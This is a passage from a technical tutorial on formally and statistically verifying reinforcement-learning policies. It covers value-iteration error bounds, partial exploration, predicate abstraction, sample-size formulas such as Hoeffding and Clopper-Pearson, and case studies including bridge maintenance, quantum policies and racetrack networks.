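This also makes infinite-horizon results sensitive to very small probabilities. If a patrolling robot slips into the stairwell with probability 10⁻¹² at each step, G ¬h has probability 0. If the software rounds 10⁻¹² down to zero, that transition disappears and the computed probability becomes 1. Over 1,000 steps, the same rounding changes the result by only about 10⁻⁹. So a query with a deadline is more trustworthy when a policy network outputs extremely small action probabilities.

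### When the solver stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true probabilities from below and in general never reaches them exactly. A common rule is to stop once a round changes no value by more than some tolerance, such as 0.000001. However, the values can change this little in a round while still being far from the true probabilities.

Consider a state that stays put with probability 0.9998 and moves to the goal or to a hole with probability 0.0001 each. By symmetry, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. After n rounds, value iteration has reached 0.5 · (1 − 0.9998ⁿ), and the next round adds 0.0001 · 0.9998ⁿ. This addition falls to 0.000001 after about 23,000 rounds, so a solver with that tolerance stops and returns 0.495. The error is 0.005, about 5,000 times the tolerance.

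This kind of error is most harmful when the query is about a hazard. The same run of the solver would report 0.495 for falling into the hole, again too low, so the policy would look safer than it is. If every run of a model must end in one of two outcomes, a simple test is to compute both probabilities and check that they add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.99, which reveals the error. In the sepsis study, survival (0.8751) and death (0.1249) add up to 1.

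How often this matters in practice is less clear. According to *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), plain value iteration had come close enough to the correct result on most case studies up to that time. But the user cannot tell from the output whether a new model is an exception. The most likely exceptions are chains in which a run stays undecided for a long time, and a cautious policy that mostly waits can produce such a chain.

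Interval iteration runs two sequences. One starts at 0 and rises, and the other starts at 1 in every undecided state and falls. The true value always lies between them, so the gap bounds the error, and the solver stops when the gap is small enough. In the example, the interval is 0.495 to 0.505 after 23,000 rounds, and the gap reaches 0.000001 after about 69,000 rounds.

The upper sequence converges to the correct values only if the solver first sets x to 0 in every state that cannot reach the goal. For example, if two corridors lead only to each other and both start at 1, each update replaces one's value with the other's, so their upper bounds stay at 1. The graph search from the LTL procedure finds such corridors before the iteration starts.

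Interval iteration can be slow, and later methods give the same kind of guarantee with less computation. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents one that writes the answer as the probability of reaching the goal within k steps, plus the probability of still being undecided after k steps times the value from there on. That last value is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and the highest value of any undecided state. With only one undecided state, as in the example, a single step gives x = 0.0001 + 0.9998 · x, and so x = 0.5 exactly. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a similar chain on which the interval method needs 682 rounds for a precision of 10⁻⁶ and sound value iteration needs one, though few real models can be solved this quickly.

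Optimistic value iteration first runs plain value iteration until it seems to have converged, which gives a lower bound. It then guesses somewhat higher values and recomputes them once. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. In the example, a guess of 0.51 drops to 0.509998 and passes, while a guess of 0.496 rises slightly and fails. After a failed guess, the method runs more iterations and tries again, which can make it slower than competing methods on difficult models.

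Storm's default tolerance is 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1 for the fruit game, the reported winning probability fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815. At the default setting, plain value iteration, optimistic value iteration and policy iteration all agreed on that game. When a verdict depends on a threshold, it is sensible to use a method with guaranteed bounds and report the interval. The bounds protect against stopping early, but not against rounding errors or solver bugs, for which independently checked solvers exist.

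A solver can compute a precise answer from a model whose probabilities are inaccurate. In the same game, if each die probability can differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best winning probability can be anywhere from 0.4315 to 0.7961.

### Three recent case studies

Gross has applied COOL-MC's procedure to policies from different sources. One study models the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Each year, the policy chooses for each bridge between doing nothing, minor work, major work and replacement, within a shared budget that refills every four years. The reward favours keeping the bridges standing at low cost. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions, and the policy is a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons.

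*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) examines policies that run on quantum circuits, where the random outcome of measuring the circuit selects the action. Real hardware requires estimating the action probabilities from many repeated measurements, but the verifier calculates them from a matrix that describes the circuit's state. It then builds the chain as for any other stochastic policy. The tests use Freeway (a chicken crosses a busy road), Frozen Lake (an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it) and a small skiing task, each with a conventionally trained network for comparison.

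| Policy | Probability of | Result | States | Transitions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | any bridge failing | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51.1 |
| Bridges | any bridge in critical condition | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 100,444 | 20.1 |
| Bridges | any bridge in poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 31,494 | 6.5 |
| Bridges | budget running out | 0.00000117 | 27,033 | 216,187 | 56.6 |
| Freeway, quantum | reaching the goal | 0.621 | 496 | 2,080 | 84 |
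| Freeway, conventional | reaching the goal | 0.7 | 496 | 2,080 | 4 |
| Frozen Lake, quantum | reaching the goal | 0.03 | 17 | 48 | 6 |
| Frozen Lake, conventional | reaching the goal | 0.04 | 17 | 48 | 0.2 |
| Skiing, quantum | reaching the goal | 0.437 | 7 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Skiing, conventional | reaching the goal | 0.45 | 7 | 12 | 0.03 |

For the bridges, fixing the policy cut the number of transitions by a factor of more than 200. The chain's size also depends on the query, because the construction stops at states where the formula is already decided. For the query about poor condition, a run needs no further exploration once it reaches poor condition, so the chain has fewer than a fifth as many states as the one for the failure query.

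The policy lets a bridge fail with probability 0.0355, or in about one run in 28. Checking the full MDP showed that the best policy for that query never lets a bridge fail, so the shortfall comes from training and not from the budget. The policy would meet a limit of 5% but not one of 1%, and somebody has to set that limit beforehand. Gross warns that the deterioration rates are artificial, so none of these figures describes real bridges. The probability of the budget running out is about as small as Storm's default tolerance. Gross compares it with values of 0.00000202 and 0.00000047 for slightly smaller and larger budgets, but differences on that scale are meaningful only if the solver's actual error is well below them.

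The same method can diagnose a policy. Gross fixed the network's "year" input to the last four years while time in the model advanced normally, and the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. The network evidently does less maintenance near the end of the planning period, since a collapse after that period does not reduce its reward. Such checks can be slow. When he instead fixed the input for the position in the budget cycle, each check took between 1,788 and 2,540 seconds. Even the largest of these chains had only about 10% more transitions than the unaltered one, so chain size alone does not predict the running time.

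In the quantum study, both kinds of policy reach the same states, but the quantum ones take about 15 to 30 times as long because every state requires a simulation of the circuit. The matrix for n quantum bits has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, which is about a million entries at 10 quantum bits and a trillion at 20, so the approach suits small circuits. Hardware noise changes the action probabilities, so each assumed noise level gives a new chain to solve. Random bit flips made every quantum policy worse. Mild energy loss in the circuit improved the skiing policy enough to beat the conventional one by 27%, but the advantage disappeared as the noise grew. These results are exact for the assumed noise, but a physical device may have a different kind.

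In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two large language models write the weights of small policy networks from a task description, without any training, and then checked the networks with COOL-MC. The tasks were Frozen Lake (17 states, best possible probability 0.822), a taxi that must complete two trips without running out of fuel (8,560 states, best possible probability 1) and a trader who must reach a target capital (14,551 states, best possible probability 1). Networks from all 18 runs came within 0.0001 of the best possible value, a margin Gross chose to allow for Storm's numerical error. A result of "1" at that margin could still mean one failure in 10,000 episodes, and ruling that out would require a graph check.

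The taxi example also shows that a policy's accuracy is a poor guide to its satisfaction probability. Gross compared each network's choices with the optimal ones, state by state. Two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both trips with probability 1, because their mistakes did not affect the result from the starting position. He then added a safety requirement that, until both trips are done, the taxi never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met this requirement with probability 0. After the language model was given that result and edited the weights, the probability rose to 1.

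He also ran the six networks written for two trips on a model with three. Four completed the third trip with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Those two failed in states that the two-trip model never explores, because its runs end with the second trip.

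## Finite models too large to enumerate

A model with ten variables that each take ten values has 10¹⁰ states, and an eleventh such variable makes it 10¹¹. This growth is called state explosion. Storing one 8-byte number per state takes 80 gigabytes for the smaller model. Building the chain would also take too long. Gross and Spieker's program needed 1,325 seconds for the 15,625 states of the grid world with two obstacles, and at that rate 10¹⁰ states would take about 27 years.

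Fixing the policy helps if it keeps runs within a small part of the model, as it did for the three bridges, but not if random disturbances can change every variable. For example, if each of the ten variables has some chance of moving up or down by one at every step, whatever the action, runs can reach all 10¹⁰ states under every policy.

Most of those states may still be very unlikely. Suppose each variable has its normal value 99% of the time, independently of the others. At any given step, the probability that at most two variables are off their normal values is 0.9999, and only 3,736 states meet this condition. The probability that a 100-step run leaves this set is at most about 0.011. But if each variable is equally likely to take any of its ten values, every state has probability 10⁻¹⁰, and a program must examine 99% of the states to account for 99% of the probability.

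Partial exploration works well when the probability is concentrated in a few states. Policy predicate abstraction analyzes states in groups, so it can also work when the probability is spread out, if many states behave alike.

### Partial exploration

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, keep a lower and an upper bound on the probability at each state and improve them only where simulated runs go. For a fixed policy and a hazard, the procedure is:

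1. Give every state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Set both to 1 in hazard states and both to 0 in states where the run has ended safely.
2. Simulate a run from the start. In each state, compute the possible next states and their probabilities, and move to one of them, preferably one with a large gap between its bounds.
3. When the run ends, go back along it. Replace each state's lower bound with the weighted average of its successors' lower bounds, and do the same for the upper bounds.
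4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gap at the start is below the chosen tolerance.

The program computes successors only when it needs them, so it never has to hold the whole model in memory.

Suppose a robot enters a short corridor with probability 0.99 and a warehouse with a billion states with probability 0.01. From the corridor it falls into a hole with probability 0.05 and otherwise reaches its goal. After exploring only the corridor, the program has a lower bound of 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 on the probability of a fall. The upper bound is 0.0495 + 0.01 = 0.0595, which allows for a fall on every run that enters the warehouse. This proves that the policy keeps the probability of a fall below 6%. To check a limit of 5%, the program would have to explore part of the warehouse.

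Brázdil and colleagues compared the method with PRISM's fastest engine on three network protocols and a fourth model called mer. They ran it on full MDPs, where the program follows the action with the highest upper bound and so computes the maximum probability over all policies. The table gives the largest version of each model:

| Model | States | PRISM (s) | Next state drawn at random (s) | Next state with the largest gap (s) |
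|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 |
| wlan | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| firewire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 |
| mer | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 67.3 | 2.41 |

On average, the program visited about a thousandth of the states. When the wlan model grew from 345,000 to 5 million states, PRISM's time rose from 7 to 83 seconds, while partial exploration still took about half a second.

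The choice of the next state matters most when decisive events are rare, as they usually are in safety problems. In the mer model, changing one probability from 0.9999 to 0.0001 made some important states hard to reach. The running time rose from 10.9 to 67.3 seconds when the program drew next states at random, but stayed below 3 seconds when it moved towards the largest gap.

None of these models contains a neural policy. Adding one should be straightforward, since the program could run the network on each state it visits, as COOL-MC does, but the speed-ups might differ. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues warn in their extended treatment, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), that some models require exploring almost every state, in which case the method saves nothing. They also correct errors in the 2014 proofs, so the later paper is the better reference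 for the guarantees.

Partial exploration can't easily use the faster solvers from the previous section. It needs upper bounds throughout to determine which states to explore next, but optimistic value iteration doesn't supply them, and sound value iteration has to update all states together. A current implementation is version 2.0 of the Partial Exploration Tool (PET). *Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) extends the tool to models with two opposing players.

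### When the upper bound gets stuck

A policy may be fixed while other choices in the model remain open. For example, the robot may share the warehouse with a forklift, and the modeller may not know how likely the driver is to turn left or right. The usual solution is to assume the worst case by computing a maximum over the driver's choices. The upper bound can then stop falling while still far too high.

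Suppose the forklift is in room A, from which it can only go to room B. From B, it can return to A or enter a crossing, where it hits the robot with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves for good. The maximum probability of a collision is 0.5 from either room. The updates for the upper bounds are

U(A) = U(B)

U(B) = max(U(A), 0.5)

Both upper bounds start at 1 and stay there, because any shared value from 0.5 to 1 satisfies these equations. Driving back and forth forever never causes a collision, but the upper bounds still allow for one with probability 1.

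Rooms A and B form an end component, a set of states and actions that allow a run to stay inside the set forever and to get from any of its states to any other. Because the driver can always get from one room to the other, both rooms have the same maximum probability. The program can therefore merge them into one state and delete the moves between them. The only remaining action is to enter the crossing, so the next update lowers the upper bound to 0.5. An end component's probability is 1 if it contains a hazard state, and 0 if it contains no hazard and no action leaves it.

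Brázdil and colleagues search for end components only among states the program has already visited, because searching the whole model would defeat the purpose of partial exploration. They start a search when a simulated run exceeds a set length. An end component that lies entirely within the visited states is also an end component of the full model, so merging it is safe.

If the fixed policy leaves no choices open, a cycle that the forklift can leave does not stop the upper bounds from converging. Suppose that from B the forklift returns to A with probability 0.9 and enters the crossing with probability 0.1. Then U(B) = 0.9 · U(A) + 0.1 · 0.5, and repeated updates bring U(A) and U(B) down to 0.5. As in interval iteration, only sets of states that cannot be left need special treatment.

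### Grouping states with predicates

Policy predicate abstraction is a method for verifying neural policies without visiting states one by one. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends it to environments with random outcomes. A predicate is a condition on the state variables, such as x + y ≤ 1. The method puts two states in the same group when each predicate has the same truth value in both, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ groups.

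To check whether the policy can move from one group of states to another, the method uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. The constraints require a state in the first group where the network picks a given action and that action leads to the second group. If such a state exists, the abstraction includes the move.

This makes the abstraction pessimistic. For example, a robot starts at position 0 of a corridor with positions 0 to 99 and moves one position at a time. Positions from 90 on are hazardous. The policy moves right from positions 0 to 50 and left from 51 to 79. From 80 on it moves right again, because training never covered that region. The robot never gets past position 51. But if the only predicate is x ≥ 90, all safe positions form one group, and the solver reports a failure because the policy can move from that group into the hazard,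 from position 89 to 90. The failure is spurious, because the robot never reaches position 89.

Adding the predicate x ≤ 51 fixes the problem. The policy never leaves the group of positions from 0 to 51, so it never enters the hazard. This proof needs only two predicates, and would need no more if the corridor had a billion positions.

When an action has random outcomes, the abstraction records the group each outcome leads to and the outcome's probability, for example 0.9 for success and 0.1 for dropping a block. In the experiments, this took little more time than an abstraction without probabilities, presumably because each action has only a few possible outcomes.

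Probabilities also create a new kind of spurious failure. Suppose a gust pushes a robot left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.3. Only the left push leads to the hazard from starting position P, and only the right push does from Q, so the true failure probability is 0.3 from either position. If P and Q are in the same group, the abstraction can combine the two paths and give 0.6. The policy meets a limit of 0.4, but the abstraction doesn't show this until a new predicate separates P from Q.

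The full algorithm checks whether the failure probability stays within a given limit for every starting state, assuming the worst case for any choices left open:

1. Start with one predicate, which marks the unsafe states.
2. Build the abstraction and find its highest failure probability. If this is within the limit, report "safe".
3. Otherwise, collect paths to the unsafe states, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the limit.
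4. Check whether the environment allows each path, and whether enough of them can begin in the same starting state.
5. Check whether the policy would follow each of these paths, and whether it would follow all of them from one common starting state. This step comes last because it requires constraints for the network, which are expensive to solve.
6. If every check succeeds, report "unsafe". If one fails, add predicates that separate the states it wrongly treated as alike, and return to step 2.

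The new predicates depend on which check failed. If the environment rules out a path, the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. In the corridor this gives x ≥ 89, then x ≥ 88 and so on down to x ≥ 80. The proof therefore takes ten rounds, though the single predicate x ≤ 51 would have completed it. If the policy rules out a path, the algorithm separates the state found by the solver from the states that runs actually reach. The predicates gradually approximate the boundary between states where the policy chooses different actions.

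Vinzent and colleagues prove that both verdicts are correct and that the algorithm always terminates. It terminates because each round separates at least two states that were in the same group, and there are finitely many states. In the worst case, the algorithm continues until every state has its own group, which amounts to enumerating the model.

### Results on planning problems

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on three planning problems. In Blocksworld, blocks may fall onto the table, and having too many there is unsafe. In the 8-puzzle, sliding tiles may slip into unsafe positions. In Transport, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Some had a filter that restricted them to actions allowed in the current state.

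The program raised or lowered the limit in steps of 0.05 and kept its predicates from one limit to the next. It stopped when its lower and upper bounds were at most 0.05 apart, or when it reached 12 hours or 4 gigabytes of memory. A 2025 workshop version of the paper, also by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, lists the time spent checking reported failures (steps 3 to 6) and the largest number of paths collected. These are some of the results:

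| Problem | Neurons per layer | Filter | Failure probability | Total time (s) | Time on checks (s) | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | no | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 | 1 | 75 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 | 1 | 258 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | no | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 | 1 | 29 |
| 4 blocks | 16 | yes | 0.41 to 0.65 | limit reached | 43,036 | 74,220 |
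| 8-puzzle | 32 | yes | 0.1 to 1 | limit reached | 191 | 2 |
| Transport | 16 | no | 0.1 to 1 | limit reached | 113 | 2 |

The program finished on 16 of 32 policies. Ten of those 16 fail with probability 0.95 or more, and the lowest upper bound on failure probability for any policy was 0.19. The experiments show that the method can expose bad policies and bound the failure probability of mediocre ones, but not that it can prove a failure probability below 1%, which a safety case might need.

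Filters made verification much harder. It reached the time or memory limit for nine of the 13 policies with a filter. A deployed system is likely to need some rule for actions that aren't allowed, so the version with filters may be more realistic.

Vinzent and colleagues compared policy predicate abstraction with the general model checkers Storm, PRISM, PET, ePMC and Modest. Because these tools don't accept a neural network as input, the team wrote the network into the model as an automaton and, for three of the tools, also had to round its values. Every tool ran out of time or memory on every policy, except that Storm solved a 6-block problem in 180 seconds. Policy predicate abstraction took less than 80 seconds on the same problem.

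This shows that writing the network into the model works badly. It is weaker evidence about COOL-MC, which avoids this step and handled a bridge policy far larger than any network in these experiments. For a large network whose induced chain fits in memory, it is better to try building and solving the chain first.

Policy predicate abstraction also has a narrower scope. It needs integer variables with fixed ranges and a policy that picks one action per state, and it checks only whether the policy avoids unsafe states. The workshop paper leaves proofs that a policy eventually reaches a goal to future work. Partial exploration can handle any LTL formula by exploring the product of the model and the formula's automaton.

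### When more time will not help

If the user stops either method early, it returns an interval that contains the true probability for the model. Whether that interval is good enough depends on the limit being checked. Ten of the 16 unfinished runs ended with an interval of 0.1 to 1, which is wide but still proves that the policy fails a limit of 5%, so no further computation is needed to check that limit.

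During partial exploration, it helps to record the gap between the bounds at the initial state and the number of visited states at regular intervals. If the gap shrinks quickly while the number of states grows slowly, the program is worth running for longer. If each further reduction requires visiting a proportional share of the model, the probability is spread too evenly and the program will end up enumerating the whole model. A shorter deadline may help, since runs then have less time to reach unusual states. If the upper bound stays at 1 while the program keeps revisiting the same states, it probably hasn't merged an end component.

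In the six 8-puzzle runs that reached a limit, policy predicate abstraction spent nearly all its time building and searching the abstraction, and less than 1% checking reported failures. Adding predicates creates more groups of states and more solver queries, so later rounds tend to be slower. A smaller network or a simpler model is more likely to help than another day of computing.

For the 4-block policy with a filter, by contrast, the program spent almost the full 12 hours on checks, because the failure probability was spread over tens of thousands of unlikely paths. Choosing a limit further from the true value can help in such cases. For another 4-block policy with a filter, the program refuted limits up to 0.1 in about 15 minutes and proved a limit of 0.5 in 34 minutes, but it could not decide limits of 0.2 or 0.3 in 12 hours.

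## Checking by simulation when the model can only be sampled

Every method so far requires a model that lists the transition probabilities. A physics engine with random disturbances does not list them, and only returns a next state for a given state and action. Other models list their probabilities but are too large for both partial exploration and predicate abstraction. In either case, statistical model checking can still run the policy many times, count how often it meets the requirement, and attach a confidence guarantee to the result.

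### How many runs a claim needs

For a requirement with a deadline, the procedure is:

1. Choose an error ε and an acceptable chance δ of a wrong answer, and compute the number of runs n from them.
2. Draw a starting state. At each step, let the policy pick an action, let the simulator return the next state, and advance the automaton of the formula.
3. Stop when the verdict is certain or the deadline has passed. Record 1 if the run met the requirement and 0 otherwise.
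4. After n independent runs, report their average p̂ with the interval from p̂ − ε to p̂ + ε.

Let p be the satisfaction probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average lands far from it:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The right side is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states, because each run contributes a single 0 or 1 however large the model is. A larger model may need longer runs, but the program only has to store the current state. Reducing the error tenfold to 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 1.84 million runs, while raising the confidence to 99.9% at an error of 0.01 takes only 38,005.

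Hoeffding's formula allows for the worst case, a probability near 0.5. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which contains every value of p that would make the observed count reasonably likely. It never needs more than 9,701 runs for the same precision, and it is much narrower near 0 and 1, where safety requirements usually lie. After 18,445 runs without a failure, Clopper-Pearson puts the failure probability below 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for Hoeffding's bound.

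Simulation takes too long when the limit on the failure probability is very low. For a limit of q, the argument that gave 299 failure-free runs for a limit of 1% requires n failure-free runs, where (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. A limit of one in a million requires about 3.0 million failure-free runs, which would take three and a half days on one processor core at a tenth of a second per run. A limit of one in a billion would take about nine and a half years.

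Importance sampling, which Brázdil and colleagues mention as a remedy, simulates a harsher environment and corrects for it. If a gust has probability 0.0001 per step and the simulation raises this to 0.1, each gust multiplies the run's weight by 0.001, and each calm step multiplies it by 0.9999/0.9. The tester must know the true probability of a gust, so the method doesn't work with a sealed simulator.

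The sequential probability ratio test can finish much sooner if the tester only needs to know whether a policy stays within a limit. Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, and the tester accepts either verdict for policies that fail between 4% and 6% of the time. The tester starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 0.06/0.04 after each failure and by 0.94/0.96 after each success, and reports "limit broken" if it reaches 20 or "limit kept" if it falls to 1/20. For policies outside the 4% to 6% range, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 5%. A policy that never fails passes after 143 runs.

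### Intervals that claim too much

Many textbooks give the 95% interval p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for the failure probability. When no run fails, the interval has zero width. A policy with a failure probability of 0.001 gets through 1,000 runs without failing about 37% of the time, and the interval then contains only zero, which would mean that the policy never fails.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers. Five of eight tools used a sound method for estimating probabilities when the user fixed the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user fixed the precision and the tool decided when to stop. PRISM's defaults were unsound in both settings.

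The usual fault in the second setting is peeking, where the tool recomputes the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. The chance results that make an interval narrow also tend to make it miss the true value. Budde and colleagues measured the effect on expected rewards in 44 benchmark instances, repeating each 5,000 times. In the worst instance, peeking produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 72.3% of the time. The textbook interval with a fixed 1,000 runs contained it 90.8% of the time in its worst instance. Computing n beforehand, as in the procedure above, avoids peeking.

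A tester can also peek by hand. Suppose one of the 3.0 million runs fails. The tester looks up how many runs would support the same claim with one failure, finds that it is 4.74 million, and adds 1.74 million more, which all succeed. Either number of runs would have been sound if fixed in advance. But a policy whose failure probability is exactly one in a million now has two chances to pass, and it passes with probability 7.6% instead of 5%.

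### Requirements without a deadline

A finite run can confirm F b but not refute it, because a robot that has not reached the base after 10,000 steps may be about to arrive or may be stuck for good. The share of runs that reach the base within 10,000 steps therefore supports a lower bound on the probability of F b but no upper bound. For G ¬h, the share of runs that stay safe supports only an upper bound, which is far too high if the robot has a small chance of slipping into the stairwell at every step. For GF b, finite runs alone support neither bound.

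Knowing more about the chain can close this gap. The easiest case is a model in which every run eventually reaches a final state that the simulator can recognise, such as "crashed" or "arrived". Budde and colleagues note that most verification benchmarks have this form.

Without such final states, it is enough to know that the chain is finite and that no positive transition probability is below some p_min. Suppose p_min is 0.01 and a run keeps revisiting the same set of states. If a transition led out of the set, the run would take it with probability at least 0.01 on each visit to the state where it starts. After 688 visits to each state, the chance of having missed an exit is below 0.001. The program can then treat the set as a bottom component and test it against the Streett pairs. This chance of error counts towards δ, and the program now has to store the states it has visited, possibly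 all the states in the model.

A limit on the number of states, together with p_min, also gives a safe length for runs, but it is usually too long to be practical. With five states and a p_min of 0.05, runs need about 74 million steps to guarantee that at most 1% of them are still undecided. Brázdil and colleagues obtain lower and upper bounds from samples, even when the model leaves choices open, by treating a region as an end component once a run has stayed there long enough. They present this algorithm mainly as a proof that such bounds are possible.

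Average times are harder to estimate than probabilities, because a few very long runs can dominate the average. In an example from Budde and colleagues, the outcome is 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise, so the true average is 1. A sample of 500 runs contains the large value only 39% of the time, and the textbook confidence interval contained the true average about equally often. Samples can still give a lower bound on the expected hitting time. With 18,445 runs, setting the longest 1% of the times to zero and averaging all the times, including the zeros, gives such a bound at 95% confidence. This bound can show that a robot is too slow, but to show that it is fast enough, it is better to estimate the probability that it arrives by a deadline.

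### Neural policies on a racetrack

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) applied the method to neural policies in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. (Gros is not the Gross of the COOL-MC studies.) Their program, modes, calls the network at every step and never analyses its weights. If the network picks an action that the model doesn't allow, the run moves to a special "stalled" state, so the fault shows up in the result, whereas COOL-MC would substitute an allowed action. The program requires a formal model that it can execute (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023), but the statistics would work equally well with a sealed simulator.

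The test problem was Racetrack, in which a car on a grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. Each action changes the car's speed by at most one unit in each direction, and fails with probability 20%. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. modes estimated the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal when starting from each cell of the map, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, with runs capped at 10,000 steps.

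The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of three maps, but above 0.5 over large areas of the other two. The estimates also revealed a fault that was not visible in the training reward. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average return rose slightly, but the probability of reaching the goal dropped below 0.25 in one area near the start of the track.

Gros and colleagues then enlarged one map until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell barely rose, while the time per cell grew linearly with the size of the map. The number of runs depended more on the policy than on the map. Half-trained networks, which sometimes crash and sometimes arrive, needed the most runs because 0/1 outcomes vary most when the probability is near 0.5. The whole scaling study still took 158,377 processing hours.

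Since the number of runs varied with the results, modes must have used an adaptive stopping rule. Its default at the time was probably Chen's method, which Budde and colleagues describe as sound in tests but not fully proven. The 95% is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to be right.

A tester who picks out the worst cell of such a map needs more runs. One of the maps has 990 cells, and at 95% confidence per cell, about 50 of them could be off by more than 0.01. To be 95% confident in all the cells at once, the tester divides δ by 990, which raises the number of runs per cell from 18,445 to 52,933 by Hoeffding's formula.

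### Learning a finite model from samples

Another approach is to use samples to train a small finite model. A model checker can then check new properties on that model without new runs. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, learn such a model together with a new policy that imitates the original one. When the new policy runs, an encoder turns the real state into a string of bits, the policy uses the bits to choose an abstract action, and a decoder turns that into a real action. With nine bits, the model has 512 states, few enough to solve by value iteration.

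The proof is about this new, distilled policy. Whoever deploys the original network has no proof of anything.

Two losses measure how well the finite model fits the real environment, averaged over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. L_R is the average difference between the real and the predicted reward. L_P is the average distance between the real distribution of the next state, after encoding, and the predicted one. This is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of shifting probability until one distribution turns into the other. On average over the visited states, the discounted probability of an event such as a failure then differs between the environment and the finite model by at most

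(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ)

The bound assumes that rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, that the encoder preserves all labels, and that the MDP is ergodic, which roughly means that runs keep returning to every part of the state space. Copying the labels into reserved bits satisfies the second assumption, and restarting after each episode can satisfy the third. The exact losses are unknown, but samples give upper bounds on them at a stated confidence.

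Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks with two to eight real-valued state variables. The bound on the difference in the table follows from their losses and γ = 0.99:

| Task | States in finite model | Upper bound on L_R | Upper bound on L_P | Bound on the difference | Discounted failure probability in finite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
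| Driving a weak car up a hill | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 | 0 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 68 | 0.002 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.070 |
| Holding a pendulum upright | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so these bounds don't constrain the failure probabilities in the last column. The losses for the spacecraft would have to shrink by a factor of about 1,500 to bring the bound down to 0.01. The finite models may well be more accurate than the bounds suggest. The distilled policy's value in the finite model differed from its measured value in the environment by between 0.04 and 4.3, but this comparison is based on test runs and doesn't prove anything about failures.

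Discounting also makes failure probabilities harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step t is weighted by 0.99ᵗ, so a discounted probability of 0.03 can result from either a 3% chance of failing immediately or a certain failure after about 350 steps.

An earlier version of the method, variational auto-encoded MDPs, trained on substitutes for the two losses and tended to map every real state to the same string of bits. It also predicted each bit independently, so if a step leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and to an unsafe state otherwise, it predicts a state that is both goal and unsafe a quarter of the time. The Wasserstein version predicts each bit from the ones before it and distils policies up to ten times faster. Policies that react strongly to noise, such as those for simulated robots, still take a lot of work to distil.

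### Policies with memory

Recurrent networks need no new statistics. The program resets the network's memory, called its hidden state, at the start of each run and carries it from step to step, and the run still ends in a 0 or a 1. But such runs may hardly ever reach a particular situation, such as an obstacle straight ahead after an unusual detour. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present RNN-ProVe, which holds the situation fixed and varies the memory:

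1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which states of the environment.
2. Train a classifier to recognise the hidden states that can occur in a given state.
3. For the situation of interest, draw hidden states at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy for one step on each of them, and report the share that leads to a forbidden action.

The stated error is the sum of the classifier's error rate on validation data, the sampling error of that rate, and the sampling error of the final share. Hoeffding's inequality bounds both sampling errors. For a total error of 0.05 at 99.9% confidence, if the classifier's error rate on validation data is 0.01, each sampling error can be at most 0.02, which requires 10,368 validation examples and as many accepted hidden states.

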